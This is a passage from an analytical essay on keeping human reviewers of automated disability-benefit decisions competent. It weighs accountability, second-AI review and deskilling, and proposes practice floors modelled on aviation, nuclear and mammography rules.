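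Huq would rather spend the money on auditing and improving the system, and tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet common industry standards. Pruett would then have to show that the system was flawed, not just that it made an error in her case.

Huq's evidence applies less well to Pruett than to probation because, like much of Green's, it mostly concerns predictions rather than a person's present condition. Huq also acknowledges that wider differences between sentences do not prove that more of them are wrong. Huq argues that new facts often cannot matter because the law fixes in advance which facts count. But Pruett isn't asking the agency to consider a new kind of fact. The rule may depend only on how far she can reliably walk, and the steroid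 entries are evidence of that distance.

Eugene Volokh's 2019 essay *Chief Justice Robots* applies the same results-based standard to judges. Volokh imagines a program that can write judicial opinions, which courts are now testing in the form of drafting tools. He argues that people should judge such a program by its output, regardless of how it reasons. In his proposed test, the program competes with, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human.

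For questions of law, the program must write opinions that persuade the panel. If it does so reliably, Volokh would let it decide cases itself instead of drafting for judges, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work after making them a partner. The AI arbitrator is still at the drafting stage, since a human reviews and issues its awards.

The test is fair to machines and would also expose weak human reviewers. But a persuasive decision can be wrong about the facts. The refusal of Pruett's claim reads well, and a panel that saw only the written decision might easily accept it. Volokh therefore proposes a separate test for fact-finding, using recorded testimony and documents from cases where the truth is known with considerable confidence, perhaps because decisive evidence emerged later. The second test matters most for a benefits agency and is harder to build.

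### Correcting errors and answering for them

Huq's and Volokh's arguments are strongest if the only purpose of review is to correct errors. Even for that purpose, the skill a reviewer needs depends on the error. Taylor's reviewer mainly had to take the trouble to check, and Keogh might well have helped her. Pruett's reviewer had to know what a pattern of prescriptions meant. As machines improve, they may eliminate simple mix-ups first. Reviewers would then find fewer errors, but a larger share of them would take skill to see.

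A second purpose of human review is to provide reasons that someone is accountable for. Machines can write reasons, and Pruett's refusal came with three. Volokh points out that human judges often can't tell why they reached a decision either, and offer explanations they hope will persuade. But an agency can't discipline a program for a careless refusal, and voters can't remove it from office.

A minister can answer for thousands of refusals without being able to decide a single claim, because the minister can order changes and can lose office. Keogh needs more skill to answer for Pruett's refusal. He could take the blame for it, but if she asks why two courses of steroids do not suggest two bad flares, he can only repeat the machine's reasons, much as one of the accountants pasted in the program's answer to the tax agency. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) describes a similar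 concern raised by Melanie Fink, who teaches European law there. Officials may be formally accountable for decisions that they lack the understanding or time to influence, which Fink calls setting the human up for failure.

### Is a sympathetic listener enough?

People also want review in order to be heard, and this purpose seems to require the least skill. Fink argues that people are poor at double-checking a machine's output but can provide the "ear" that those affected are entitled to. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, asks whether the European right to a fair trial includes a right to a human judge, and looks for an answer in human dignity, which Lefley takes to include protection from dehumanisation. On either view, a person might deserve a human hearing even if it didn't make decisions more accurate.

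Suppose the system rightly refuses a man called Dacre because he has paid too few years of contributions. No reviewer can change the result, but Dacre may still want to tell someone what the past year has been like and hear from them why the rule exists. A patient official who has never decided a claim could do this well, perhaps better than Brandt with a stack of files waiting. If respect requires only this, the agency doesn't need to preserve anyone's skill in deciding claims.

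Huq doubts that respect requires a human. A hurried official may dislike a claimant or make their private troubles feel public, and welfare claimants, who already face stigma, may find a machine less humiliating. Huq adds that the wish for a human may fade as people get used to machines. Some claimants surely prefer a machine, which is a good reason to let them choose, but not to deny a human hearing to those who want one.

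Pruett and Dacre want different things. Pruett describes the day after a shift because she thinks it should change the answer. Keogh may listen kindly for twenty minutes, but if he can't see how her account fits the steroid entries, nothing she says can affect his decision. His listening could even do harm, because she may believe that somebody has weighed her evidence and not take the case further.

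Claimants' satisfaction would not reveal the problem. Huq cites research, which others have challenged, that links having the chance to be heard by an official to obeying the law more afterwards. An agency might get the same benefit from hearings that never changed a decision.

An agency could instead split the work by having a good listener take down Pruett's account and pass it to someone who can judge it. The listener would need to ask the right questions. Brandt knew from experience to ask about the day after a shift, but a good checklist or an AI system might suggest the same question. So a hearing that can change the result needs skill somewhere in the process, though the person in the room need not have it.

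### Can the law still adapt?

Deciding cases can also change the law. Suppose lawmakers wrote the 200-metre test with stable injuries in mind. Officials who handle hundreds of arthritis claims notice that a claimant's ability to walk varies from day to day, and begin to read "can walk" as "can walk on most days". A tribunal later adopts their reading. The officials noticed that the rule fitted these claims badly because they had seen so many, although a charity or a parliamentary committee might have noticed too. Huq accepts that human decisions can help the law develop, but argues that other institutions can do this work and that it doesn't justify a right for each individual.

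Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI to change what people want from the law. They contrast equitable justice, in which a judge uses discretion and moral judgment, with codified justice, which values standard treatment. AI offers the strengths of codified justice, which are cheap decisions that at least look impartial, so people may come to expect more codified justice and value discretion less. A review of the article in Jotwell illustrates this with video refereeing in football. The video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but it only advises the referee on penalties and sendings-off, where fans have traditionally expected the referee to consider fairness. Even as advice, the video may lead fans to expect accuracy instead.

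This argument does not depend on reviewers losing skill. The public can lose patience with football referees' discretion even if the referees are as good as ever. The argument's closest link to the supply of reviewers is recruitment. Re and Solow-Niederman warn that the "appeal of being a human judge may dwindle", so the profession might attract different people even if it trained them as well as before. The effect may be smaller in disability benefit decisions than in criminal courts, because agencies already use standard tables for many of these decisions.

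Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, worries that law will stop changing once officials translate it into software. The translation involves choices that few people see. In one experiment, researchers asked programmers to automate the enforcement of New York speed limits. Programmers told to follow the letter of the law wrote software that issued an average of about 498 tickets, while the software of those told to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5 for the same scenario. Habit, cost and lobbying make it hard for an agency to change its reading of the law once it has built a system around it. The system also needs regular retraining, which costs money.

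Loss of skill plays a small part in Crootof's argument, as one of several reasons a human might stop questioning the machine, along with too much trust in it and changes in who becomes a judge. But lock-in could also happen with fully skilled reviewers. An agency that wants consistency will let them depart from the system only in exceptional cases, and when society changes, an outdated rule produces unfair results in ordinary cases. Brandt might see that the 200-metre test was failing hundreds of people and still lack the authority to act. Newer systems that take instructions in plain language may be easier to revise than the software Crootof had in mind, but someone still has to notice that the instructions need revising.

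### Adams-Prassl's case against the general right

Jeremias Adams-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) considers the motivations for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl's earlier outline, *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), gives part of the reasoning, which is that one rule can't suit fields as different as consumer finance and health care, that national authorities and courts disagree about when the rule applies, and that human intervention can sometimes make decisions worse.

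Adams-Prassl would replace the general right with narrower protections. Lawmakers could ban automation for particular decisions, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does for closing a worker's account. For other decisions, people would help shape the system beforehand, regularly review its overall effects, and decide individual challenges afterwards.

That last role is the same as Pruett's review right. Britain has made a similar change. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* quotes Adams-Prassl as saying that the country would no longer have a general right to a human decision, but the new law keeps human intervention after the decision. The verdict on Article 22 is therefore a poor reason to let reviewers' skills decline. If lawmakers stop requiring a human in every decision, more will depend on the people who hear challenges, and those people will have had less practice.

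### Could a second AI do the reviewing?

If people are poor reviewers, a second AI system could check the first. Huq notes that the best way to explain a complex algorithm's decision may be another algorithm. A second system could read every refusal, including those nobody contests. This would help claimants who are too ill or discouraged to ask for a review.

A second system's value as a reviewer depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first system wrongly refuses 100 people, and the second catches 90% of errors when its own mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If they are unrelated in every case, ten wrong refusals remain. But if half of the 100 arise because both systems always take "mobilising well" at face value, the second misses all 50 of those and five of the others, leaving 55. An auditor who examined only the cases where the systems disagreed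 would never see the 50. Using a different company's system might reduce the overlap, but both may have learned from similar text.

AI could also support the human reviewer. Keogh could learn from a good assistant that two short courses of steroids often mean two flares, and he might then allow Pruett's claim. That would be a gain, and it might be enough for many claimants. But he would still have trouble when the assistant was wrong. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary, notes that explanations do not necessarily help people spot cases that a system is ill-suited to, and may make them rely on it too much. Its example is a study of clinicians who received incorrect recommendations for antidepressants along with simple explanations.

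A second system may well cut errors by more than retraining every reviewer would, so an agency should probably use one. But someone must choose the second system, test it and settle the cases where the two systems disagree.

### Skills that surgeons no longer need

Some skills are not worth preserving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications with the newer methods. If an agency had required regular open operations to keep every surgeon in practice, it might have exposed patients to larger wounds for little benefit.

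Chehade's account is one surgeon's recollection and includes no complication rates, but the general point is sound and applies to benefits work too. If software reliably works out payment rates and contribution records, officials do not need to keep doing those sums by hand. Eric Poon, a health information executive whom Tanner also quotes, asks which skills clinicians need to retain, which is more useful than asking whether they should retain them all.

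The comparison with surgery is weaker for the skill of judging a disputed claim. Surgeons who use a robot still operate and still see what happens to their patients. Surgical complications also usually become apparent, unlike wrong refusals. Even in surgery, someone still had to be able to open the abdomen until newer methods could deal with complications. If a profession lets a skill lapse because it expects the machine to handle its own failures soon, the people who need help in the meantime are harmed.

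### Who can tell whether the machine is better?

In some fields, anyone can see which method works. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective system for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and that the people who then chose where to look found far fewer. A city can dig up a pipe and see what it is made of, and a screening programme can count the cancers that appear later. Where such checks are good, an agency can establish that a machine is better without relying on the judgment of the workers it replaces.

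An agency cannot directly check whether it decided a disability claim correctly. It could follow people after a refusal and record who goes into hospital or returns to work, but working would not prove that the refusal was correct. Pruett, for example, might keep cleaning classrooms in pain because she has no other income. The usual standard for a correct decision is therefore what competent people decide after looking carefully at all the evidence. Huq's well-calibrated machine and the second AI system both need such a standard.

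This matters most for new kinds of case. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a year, and its system decides 99% of them correctly. A new virus then leaves some people exhausted for months although their test results are normal. They make 100 of next year's 10,000 claims. The system has learned to treat normal results as a sign of good health, so it decides 60 of those 100 claims wrongly. Its overall accuracy falls only from 99% to 98.4%, which an auditor might dismiss as an ordinary fluctuation.

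Huq says that machines are unsuitable where there is too little past data, but somebody has to recognise that these claims are such a case. Brandt has never seen the illness either, and her experience might mislead her into trusting the test results. But she knows how people with other exhausting conditions describe their days, and she can ring several of these claimants and compare their answers. Other AI systems might spot the cluster first. The agency would still need people to decide a sample of the claims without relying on the machine's answer, to check whether those systems had interpreted the cluster correctly.

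This is a good reason to keep some highly skilled people, but it does not show that every claimant needs one. Volokh's example uses a panel of ten evaluators, and a country might manage with a few dozen across its benefits system. Pruett has a claim to a skilled reviewer only if her refusal might be wrong in a way that neither a second machine nor a sympathetic listener would catch.

Even a small panel needs a supply of experienced people. Volokh would use retired judges with decades of experience for some of the tests. Crootof reports that he would also replace AI judges every three years to keep up with changing values. If AI judges took over most cases after the first test, the panel for the tenth replacement would meet thirty years later. By then, few retired judges would have spent decades deciding ordinary cases themselves.

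## What would it take to keep enough competent reviewers?

A country that wants even a few dozen experts on disability claims thirty years from now has to let people decide such claims in the meantime. Aviation, nuclear power and mammography have practice floors, or minimum workloads for staying qualified. These show what a floor for reviewers might include, though there is little evidence for the specific minimums they set.

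### Floors for pilots, reactor operators and mammogram readers

US airline pilots have the simplest minimum practice requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires them to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. All three may take place in an approved simulator. Pilots who fall short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot can ask for extra manoeuvres before certifying that they are proficient.

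The rule includes no justification for setting the minimum at three landings in 90 days, which is probably too few to keep manual flying sharp. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study landed six to nine times in 90 days, yet they flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots. The rule also doesn't require pilots to make the three landings by hand.

Reactor operators have to do more. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* rules require an operator at a US nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours, including a full tour of the plant, under another operator's direction before resuming normal duties. Every operator must also pass an annual operating test and a written examination as part of a training programme that repeats at least every two years.

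Ordinary shifts give operators little practice with emergencies, so the programme adds emergency exercises, often on a simulator. Operators practise for a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and for a faulty automatic control system every two years. The rules give no evidence for the required number of shifts either. But the annual test could reveal that an operator's skills had declined even though they had worked enough shifts, and the pilots' floor has no such test of its own.

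Researchers have studied reading volumes most closely in mammography. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* requires US physicians who interpret mammograms to read at least 960 in 24 months. New readers normally start with 240 under supervision. Those who later fall short must read another 240 under supervision, or enough to bring their total back to 960, whichever is fewer. A physician could meet the requirement by reading all 960 in the first six months and none in the next eighteen. They could also use AI for every reading, because the rule doesn't require unaided practice.

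A minimum experience requirement meant to keep reviewers competent can also reduce their number. In *Quality Standards and Certification Requirements for Mammography Facilities; Personnel Requirements* (1996), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sets the standards for mammography, conceded that numbers alone cannot guarantee competence and that no national test of continuing competence existed. It kept a minimum, equivalent to 40 mammograms a month, because it believed that some experience was necessary. When commenters later asked for a higher number, FDA (2023) declined because physicians who could not reach it would have to stop reading mammograms and some patients would lose access to screening.

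Other countries set much higher minimums than the US, where the requirement averages 480 readings a year. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* gives 2,000 a year for Australia and at least 5,000 for European countries. Of the studies it cites on whether people who read more mammograms catch more cancers, eight found no link, five found that they do, and one found a curved relationship. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* reports that radiologists in Norway performed best when they read between 4,000 and 10,000 a year. Those who read more than 10,000 missed more cancers, possibly because they were tired or rushed.

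Lack of practice may mainly increase false alarms. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The seven who did not routinely read mammograms caught 84% of the cancers, compared with 85% for the routine readers, but they correctly cleared only 56% of the women without cancer, compared with 66%. Seven people is a small group, and they may have differed in other ways. If the same happens in benefits work, out-of-practice reviewers would catch about as many wrong refusals but overturn more sound ones. An agency that counted only the wrong refusals caught would miss those extra errors.

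A low minimum caseload also makes it hard to tell who is competent. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that someone who reads 500 screening mammograms a year may see only two or three cancers. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a physician would need to read about 2,770 a year before anyone could be 95% confident that their performance was adequate. Reviewers would therefore need to pass a test as well as handle a minimum number of cases, as reactor operators do.

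### Germany's random selection of tax cases

Germany has a rule that gives officials ordinary cases to work on, although its purpose is not to keep them competent as reviewers. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices use automated risk management systems to decide which cases need further investigation. It sets four minimum conditions. Random selection must send enough cases to officials for full examination. Officials must examine the cases that the system flags, and must be able to choose others for full examination themselves. The tax authorities must also regularly check whether the system achieves its aims.

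The stated aim is to tax people uniformly and lawfully, with some regard to administrative cost. The random sample tests the system because it can reveal errors in returns that neither the software nor an official found suspicious. It also gives officials practice, but only as a side effect that the provision doesn't mention.

The provision also leaves "sufficient" undefined and forbids publishing details that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, so outsiders can't work out how much practice officials get. A sample that is big enough to test a system may be too small to keep many people in practice. An agency needs to sample roughly 1,500 cases, however many it handles in total, to measure an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point. If an official needed 500 cases a year to stay competent, that sample would be enough for three officials.

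### Five ways to give reviewers practice

A benefits agency could copy the German rule and reserve a random share of routine claims for officials to decide without AI. This is the most direct remedy because it recreates the work Brandt learned from. Random selection matters because officials who received only the claims that were difficult for the system would not learn what a normal one looks like. The evidence that recent practice preserves skill comes mainly from pilots, and no study shows how many benefits claims would be enough. The agency would need more staff time, and some claimants may get worse decisions.

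Reviewers could also write down a provisional decision before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective ones worst. The experiment measured how people performed with AI, so it doesn't show whether they would stay competent without it.

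Judging a case before seeing the machine's verdict would add little work to a review, because the reviewer has to read the file anyway. But Keogh receives only contested refusals, so he knows the verdict before he opens the file, even if the agency hides the reasons. If the agency mixed in some randomly chosen routine claims, he could no longer assume that every file was a refusal.

Simulated cases would let an agency give Keogh practice without affecting any claimant. Gan and Gan cite a pooled analysis in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A benefits agency could remove the names and decisions from old files and ask trainees to decide the cases. They would learn the answer the same day instead of waiting months for an appeal, and the agency could include more errors than real caseloads contain.

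If three experts each spent forty minutes agreeing on the answer to each file, a set of 200 would take 400 hours of their time, and every trainee in the country could then use the set. The agency would have to replace files when the law changed. A trainee also can't ring the person in an old file, and ringing Pruett is how Brandt learned what the steroid courses meant. An actor or an AI system could play the claimant, but would know only what whoever wrote the file had thought to include. In 2023, the FDA rejected a proposal to require mammogram readers to do part of their continuing education on test sets with feedback, saying this might be too burdensome and reduce access.

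Under rotation, reviewers would spend part of the year in a unit that decides claims by hand. The evidence for this is indirect, but recent practice seems to matter more than total experience for pilots, so a week every two months would probably help reviewers more than three months every two years. More frequent moves would mean that someone has to take over a reviewer's unfinished cases more often, though. The agency may not need to rotate everyone. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight shared by several people, in which a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers monitor the system's behaviour over time. Under that arrangement, only the domain experts would need regular practice at deciding claims.

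AI could also teach reviewers. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After programs began beating the best humans in 2016, the players made markedly better moves and tried more moves that nobody had played before. This is strong evidence that people can get better at a task after machines surpass them. But the professionals still chose every move in their own games, so they never lost their practice. Go programs are also far stronger than any human, and a game has a clear winner, whereas nobody can be as sure that an AI tutor is right about a disability claim.

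Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, are optimistic about AI as a teacher of doctors. They describe a study in which trainee radiologists who scored lung disease on X-rays with AI's help made fewer errors and agreed with one another more. Because the trainees had the AI's help while scoring, the result doesn't show what they had learned from it. Oettl and colleagues also argue that deskilling becomes a serious concern only once a machine does a whole task by itself. The system in Pruett's case makes first decisions by itself, so their optimism may not extend to Keogh.

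Still, an AI tutor would be a cheap addition to the other remedies. Keogh could decide a claim, then ask the tutor which facts he had overlooked and why they mattered. The tutor should be a different system from the one that decides claims, or he might learn to take "mobilising well" at face value too.

Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment as they adopt AI. It is too early to know whether these safeguards work. Oettl and colleagues describe one technique for teaching hospitals, in which trainees learn to notice when they can't retrace how an AI reached its output, and to stop and evaluate the output before going on. US mammography services have older safeguards that apply with or without AI, including the reading minimum and a yearly audit from which physicians learn how their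 readings turned out.

### Measuring what reviewers can do

An agency that pays for practice needs to know whether the practice works, and it can't learn that from a headcount. Gan and Gan give an example from two years of a large AI research conference. Submissions rose by 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 32%, so each had to handle more papers. A benefits agency should separately count the people who can settle a disputed claim.

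It should then test them with the AI off, on files that include planted errors. The sensitivity index d′ turns the results into a single number. In an illustration by Gan and Gan, staff working without their automated checker catch 50% of errors and raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases:

d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.05) = 0 + 1.645 = 1.645

With the checker, the staff catch 91.1% at the same false-alarm rate, so d′ rises to about 2.99. Squaring d′ gives 2.71 without the checker and 8.96 with it, so the checker adds 6.25. People with no training in the task would score 0.25 on the squared scale, so the staff's skill accounts for the other 2.46 of the 2.71.

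To catch 90% of errors without the checker, staff would need a d′ of 2.93, which is about 3.4 times their current skill on the squared scale. That multiple would fall to about 1.7 if the organisation accepted false alarms on 20% of sound cases.

The agency should also run the checker alone on the same files. In the model, the squared d′ of people using a checker should equal the sum of their squared d′ working alone and the checker's. If it is lower, people may be deferring to the checker, or both may be relying on the same evidence. Repeating the checker's test on recent claims could also reveal that it had got worse, perhaps because a new illness had appeared.

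Tests with planted errors measure only whether reviewers can find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. They also require many files. Suppose 20 reviewers each judge 40 files, half of them with errors. At forty minutes a file, this takes about 530 hours. Scaled from Gan and Gan's figures, the standard error of the group's d′ would be about 0.125, ignoring differences between reviewers. If the reviewers caught 50% of errors at first, a second round could clearly show a decline only if that rate fell to about 36%. An agency that wanted earlier warning would have to test more often or use more files.

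### How many claims would people need to decide?

Suppose an agency receives 200,000 claims a year and 2% of them, or 4,000, go to review. If a reviewer must decide 500 cases a year to stay competent, the reviews alone can keep eight people in practice. To keep 20, the agency would need 10,000 cases, so people would also have to decide 6,000 routine claims, or 3% of the total. Each reviewer would then handle 200 contested refusals and 300 routine claims a year.

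Nobody has measured how many disability claims a reviewer needs, so the 500 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Change to the example | Routine claims that people must decide | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 3% |
| A reviewer needs only 250 cases a year | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| A reviewer needs 1,000 cases a year | 16,000 | 8% |
| Only 1% of claims go to review | 8,000 | 4% |
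| The country wants 50 reviewers | 21,000 | 10.5% |
| The agency receives only 20,000 claims a year | 9,600 | 48% |

A small country would have to give almost half its claims to people instead of the machine. It would do better to share reviewers with other agencies, rely more on simulated cases or accept a smaller pool of reviewers. A more accurate machine would probably lead to fewer reviews, so people would have to decide a larger share of routine claims.

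At forty minutes a case, the 6,000 routine claims take 4,000 hours a year, or the work of two and a half full-time officials at 1,600 hours each. That is a modest cost for an agency of this size. Fewer than two full-time people could handle all 4,000 reviews, and they would get plenty of practice, but the agency would have nobody ready to replace them if they fell ill or retired. If 20 reviewers share the routine claims and the reviews, each spends about a fifth of the year deciding cases and can do other work the rest of the time, such as auditing the system.

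Deciding the 6,000 claims keeps existing reviewers in practice but doesn't train new ones. If reviewers have thirty-year careers, two of the 20 retire every three years, and the pool shrinks unless the agency trains replacements. Suppose a newcomer needs to decide 1,000 claims a year for three years, roughly what Brandt did before the system arrived. The agency would then have about two trainees at any time. They would need another 2,000 claims a year, bringing the total to 8,000, or 4%, and someone would have to supervise them.

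### What about the people whose claims are kept for practice?

Some claimants would wait for a human decision that benefits future claimants more than it benefits them. If the machine is more accurate, they would also face a higher risk of a mistake. Suppose the machine wrongly refuses 1% of all claimants and officials wrongly refuse 4%. Officials would then wrongly refuse 240 of the 6,000 people whose routine claims they decide, while the machine would have wrongly refused 60.

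Practice can benefit the people who ask for a review. Suppose the machine wrongly refused 1,000 of those 4,000, and practice raises the share of errors that reviewers correct from 40% to 80%. Another 400 people then get the right decision, while reviewers make 180 extra mistakes among the claims kept for practice. The policy helps more people than it harms, but it helps and harms different people. If practice raised the correction rate only to 50%, the policy would help 100 people, fewer than it harmed.

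If the agency asked claimants to consent to human review, some would gladly agree, but these volunteers would not be typical claimants. People who have unusual illnesses or distrust the machine might be more likely to volunteer, and officials would again see too few ordinary claims. Claimants who need the money may also be afraid to say no to the agency that decides whether to pay them. Choosing claimants at random and letting them opt out without giving a reason would produce a better mix, as long as few opted out. The German tax rule doesn't depend on consent, which is easier to defend for a check on whether people pay the right tax than for a decision about a sick person's income.

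A double decision would reduce the harm much more. An official and the machine decide each claim separately, the official without seeing the machine's answer, and a second official settles any disagreement before the agency refuses anyone. If people and the machine rarely make the same mistakes, they would disagree on about 5% of the 6,000 claims, and settling those 300 cases would take another 200 hours. The first official would also find out quickly whether the machine agreed, though both could still be wrong.

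The agency could also remove most of the delay. It could pay claimants immediately whenever the machine would grant their claims, and let the official work on each file afterwards without knowing who had already been paid. Only people the machine would refuse would have to wait. The agency should promise not to take money back because of a practice decision, since otherwise claimants who were paid immediately would risk having to repay it. Officials might make less effort if they knew most of their decisions changed nothing, so supervisors would still need to check their work.

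None of this should leave claimants with worse decisions or a fee. A company that runs a nuclear plant must have an approved training programme for its operators, though someone else may conduct it, so training is part of the cost of running a reactor. A government could likewise require any agency that uses automated decisions to set aside money for practice. In the example, the 4,200 hours for the routine claims and the disagreements come to about 78 seconds of an official's time for each claim that the machine decides alone.

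Lenders and insurers would need a different arrangement, because they can hire reviewers their competitors have trained. A regulator could charge each company a small levy per automated decision and use the money to pay the companies that train people.
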